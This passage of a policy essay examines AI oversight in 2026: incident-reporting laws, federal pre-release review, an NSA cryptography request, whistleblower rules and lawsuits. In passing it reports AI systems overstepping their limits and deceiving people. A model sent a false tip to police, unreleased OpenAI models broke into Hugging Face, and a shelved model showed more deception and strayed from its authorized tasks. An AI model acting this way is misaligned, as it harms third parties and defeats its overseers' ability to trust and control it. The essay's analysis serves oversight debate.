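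- **The developer loses control of the model, causing death or injury.** Anthropic had arguably lost control for a moment, but nobody was hurt.
- **The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring.** This must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and show a materially higher catastrophic risk. The tip deceived the police, and a single false tip is poor evidence of a coming catastrophe.

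The tip would therefore almost certainly not qualify in any of the three states. The answer would have been less clear under the original RAISE Act. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that a "safety incident" under that version could include a model acting on its own without a user's request, which describes the tip fairly well if nobody had asked for it. But the event also had to suggest that the model could cause critical harm, and Anthropic could have argued that a false tip did not.

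The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The tip caused none of these.

| Law | Time allowed for reporting | Would the tip qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | Almost certainly not |
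| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 72 hours | Almost certainly not |
| New York RAISE Act, original version | 72 hours | Arguable |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | Almost certainly not |
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay | No |

A high threshold makes sense because companies run enormous numbers of tests, and a state office that received a report of every odd action would struggle to find the serious ones. But a threshold based mainly on deaths and billions of dollars in damage also excludes small failures that could give early warning of large ones. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses to get such warnings. The threshold would probably also exclude the break-in at Hugging Face by unreleased OpenAI models, unless those models had deceived OpenAI along the way.

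A shorter deadline would not have helped the Philadelphia police much either, because in all three states the reporting period starts only when the company discovers the incident or learns enough to suspect one, and none of the laws limits how long that can take.

### The June order and the withdrawn models

The federal government first announced a voluntary system and then acted as if companies needed its permission. Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, called for a framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Lawfare reports that officials cancelled a signing ceremony hours beforehand, after David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders called to object. One objection was that voluntary review could turn into licensing. The order Trump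 signed twelve days later expressly disclaims any licensing requirement.

On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, including Claude Fable 5. Export controls restrict what Americans may send abroad and can also restrict giving technology to a foreign national inside the United States. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5. Under such a ban, a company that cannot check every customer's nationality may have to shut out everyone. Anthropic restored both models on July 1.

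On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer its next release, the GPT-5.6 models, only to a limited number of organizations that the government had vetted. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. American companies still don't legally need permission to release a model, but a company that has watched the government take a competitor's model off the market has good reason to ask first. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that often favours lighter regulation, reached the same conclusion in June.

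Britain's embryo regulator also issues licences, but it applies criteria that Parliament wrote and publishes its reasons. The American framework was reportedly complete by early August, but the administration declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner points out that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers or who has access to it. A company can therefore face a serious consequence under a standard that outsiders cannot read. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the withdrawal had more to do with the administration's long quarrel with Anthropic over military uses of Claude than with the model's dangers, but there is no good way to test this without published reasons.

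The order also does little about research, because its review takes place shortly before release. A company could use a model internally for months before the framework applied to it. Export controls could in principle reach further, because a foreign employee who works on a controlled model may need a licence.

### The cryptography request

Federal officials' clearest recent attempt to influence research itself concerned the mathematics of encryption. In early December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays that the companies were to stop work on the subject and leave any further research to a small team that coordinated closely with the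 agency.

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted officials on what to disclose and when. They also said the findings posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies said they had restricted access to the research but did not announce a pause.

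Exactly what the government asked for remains unclear. VandeHei (2026) also reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration had asked for a pause, and that it was unclear whether every company had agreed. The NSA disputed such reports on December 8, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

VandeHei also writes that the agency examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" but considers the government's handling of the encryption problem smart and proactive. The case for secrecy is strong here because publishing the details of a weakness before banks and hospitals have replaced their encryption would help attackers, and officials feared that China might steal the work.

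Still, this accountability is limited. Officials could see and judge the research, but the public learned of their talks with the companies only months later. No published law appears to have required the companies to report what they found or to stop if asked, and a less cooperative company might have done neither. The government would also have had difficulty forbidding publication, because the First Amendment protects research papers and makes it very hard to ban speech in advance.

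### When a company stops itself

Companies sometimes voluntarily withhold models. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had shown more deception and more trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

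Shelving the release was a real sacrifice in a competitive market, which suggests that the company's internal tests can change its decisions. But a model that deceives its users and wanders from its tasks is also a poor product, so the company had both commercial and safety reasons to shelve it. A harder test would be whether the company would shelve a model that customers badly wanted and that was dangerous mainly to other people. The company may also keep using a shelved model internally.

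California's SB 53 gives some legal backing to a large developer's commitment to hold back a model. If the developer's published framework rules out releasing a model that fails certain tests, releasing it anyway would break the law. The developer could change the framework first, but it would have to publish the change.

### Government testers and whistleblowers

The United States and Britain both have government institutes that test frontier models. The American one is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the British one is the AI Security Institute. Both have relied on voluntary agreements with companies, which can invite them to test a model before its release.

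Under this arrangement, the American centre found two flaws in 2025 in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Companies have good reason to want free expert testing of this kind, but less reason to invite testers who might recommend against a profitable release. Neither institute can insist on access or order a model off the market.

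The June order gave the main role to the national security agencies instead of the civilian centre, according to Lawfare. VandeHei argues that only the NSA has the skills and staff to test the best models. That seems too strong, given what the civilian centre had already found, but the NSA certainly has more people and more experience of breaking into systems. However, its findings are usually secret, while a civilian institute can publish its methods so that other scientists can check them.

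Outsiders can also learn what happens inside a company from its employees. New York's case against GSK over paroxetine rested partly on a leaked memo. California forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who tell the state attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

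These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds a problem while training a model may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects employees who report lawbreaking. Illinois's law has similar limits. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, though New York's general labour law protects some employees who report a danger to public safety.

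### Lawsuits for and against slowing down

Two groups sued AI companies in the autumn of 2026, with opposite complaints. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported their claim that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower development. On November 12, according to Claims Journal, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued the same four companies and Meta, asking a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models.

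The subscribers' case shows how antitrust law can complicate self-regulation. The law stops competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. It applies to businesses generally and has no general exception for safety agreements. The suit may fail because public statements are weak evidence of an agreement, but it could still make companies more cautious about coordinating a pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

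The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders on the danger of the technology. New York used a similarly general law against GSK, but it had evidence of specific concealed findings and asked for disclosure. The nonprofits are asking a judge to stop an industry because of harm that has mostly not happened yet. Private plaintiffs under the California law must also show that they have lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court held in 2023 that staff time an organization diverts to fighting a practice can count as such a loss. If either suit gets far enough for the plaintiffs to demand documents, it could reveal more about internal research than the state laws do.

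### Lighter rules or stronger ones

The best argument from opponents of heavy regulation concerns government power. The James Madison Institute, which favours limited government, warns that a White House that vets models before release can extract concessions from companies whose income depends on its approval. It might first ask for security measures and later for changes to what a chatbot says about politics. The Fable episode makes this worry hard to dismiss. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing of models should include free speech protections, even though it is unclear whether a model's files count as speech.

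Clear legislation could answer much of this objection to officials' unchecked discretion by publishing the criteria, setting a deadline for decisions and letting companies appeal to a court. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues that the June order already outlines a workable system and that its main failing was leaving the system voluntary.

RANE raises the familiar objection that delay helps China, which is a real concern. The best open models are Chinese and only about four months behind the leading closed ones, so a 30-day wait would use up roughly a quarter of the lead if the company could not do its own testing at the same time. The objection applies much less to incident reports and audits, which need not delay a release.

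As with recombinant DNA, a law could also lag behind new evidence. A threshold of 10^26 operations may soon cover harmless models or miss dangerous ones. SB 53 partly allows for this by requiring a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year.

Supporters of stronger rules point to gaps in the current ones. At an event on recent failures to contain AI agents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, said that companies' voluntary reports had "proven insufficient". Arnold called for mandatory incident reporting with the power to investigate, and for more visibility into how companies use models internally. The Philadelphia case supports both requests. The police learned of the tip because Anthropic chose to publish it, and no state official had a duty to find out how it happened.

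Some of the companies also want more regulation. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on a single day at the start of December. Amodei's proposals go furthest towards regulating research. As summarized in AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), they include compulsory audits, evaluators working inside the companies, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to help develop the next one. He also suggested that the government should be able to block training as well as releases. Unlike the state laws, these proposals would make internal use of a model trigger a rule that could hold up the work.

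Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that established companies would shape the rules to keep out competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can afford evaluators and audits more easily than small ones. But a threshold of $500 million in revenue, like the one in the state laws, would spare most newcomers, and the pause would set back the leading companies most, since they have the best models to use. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that the proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. By early December Congress had enacted none of them.
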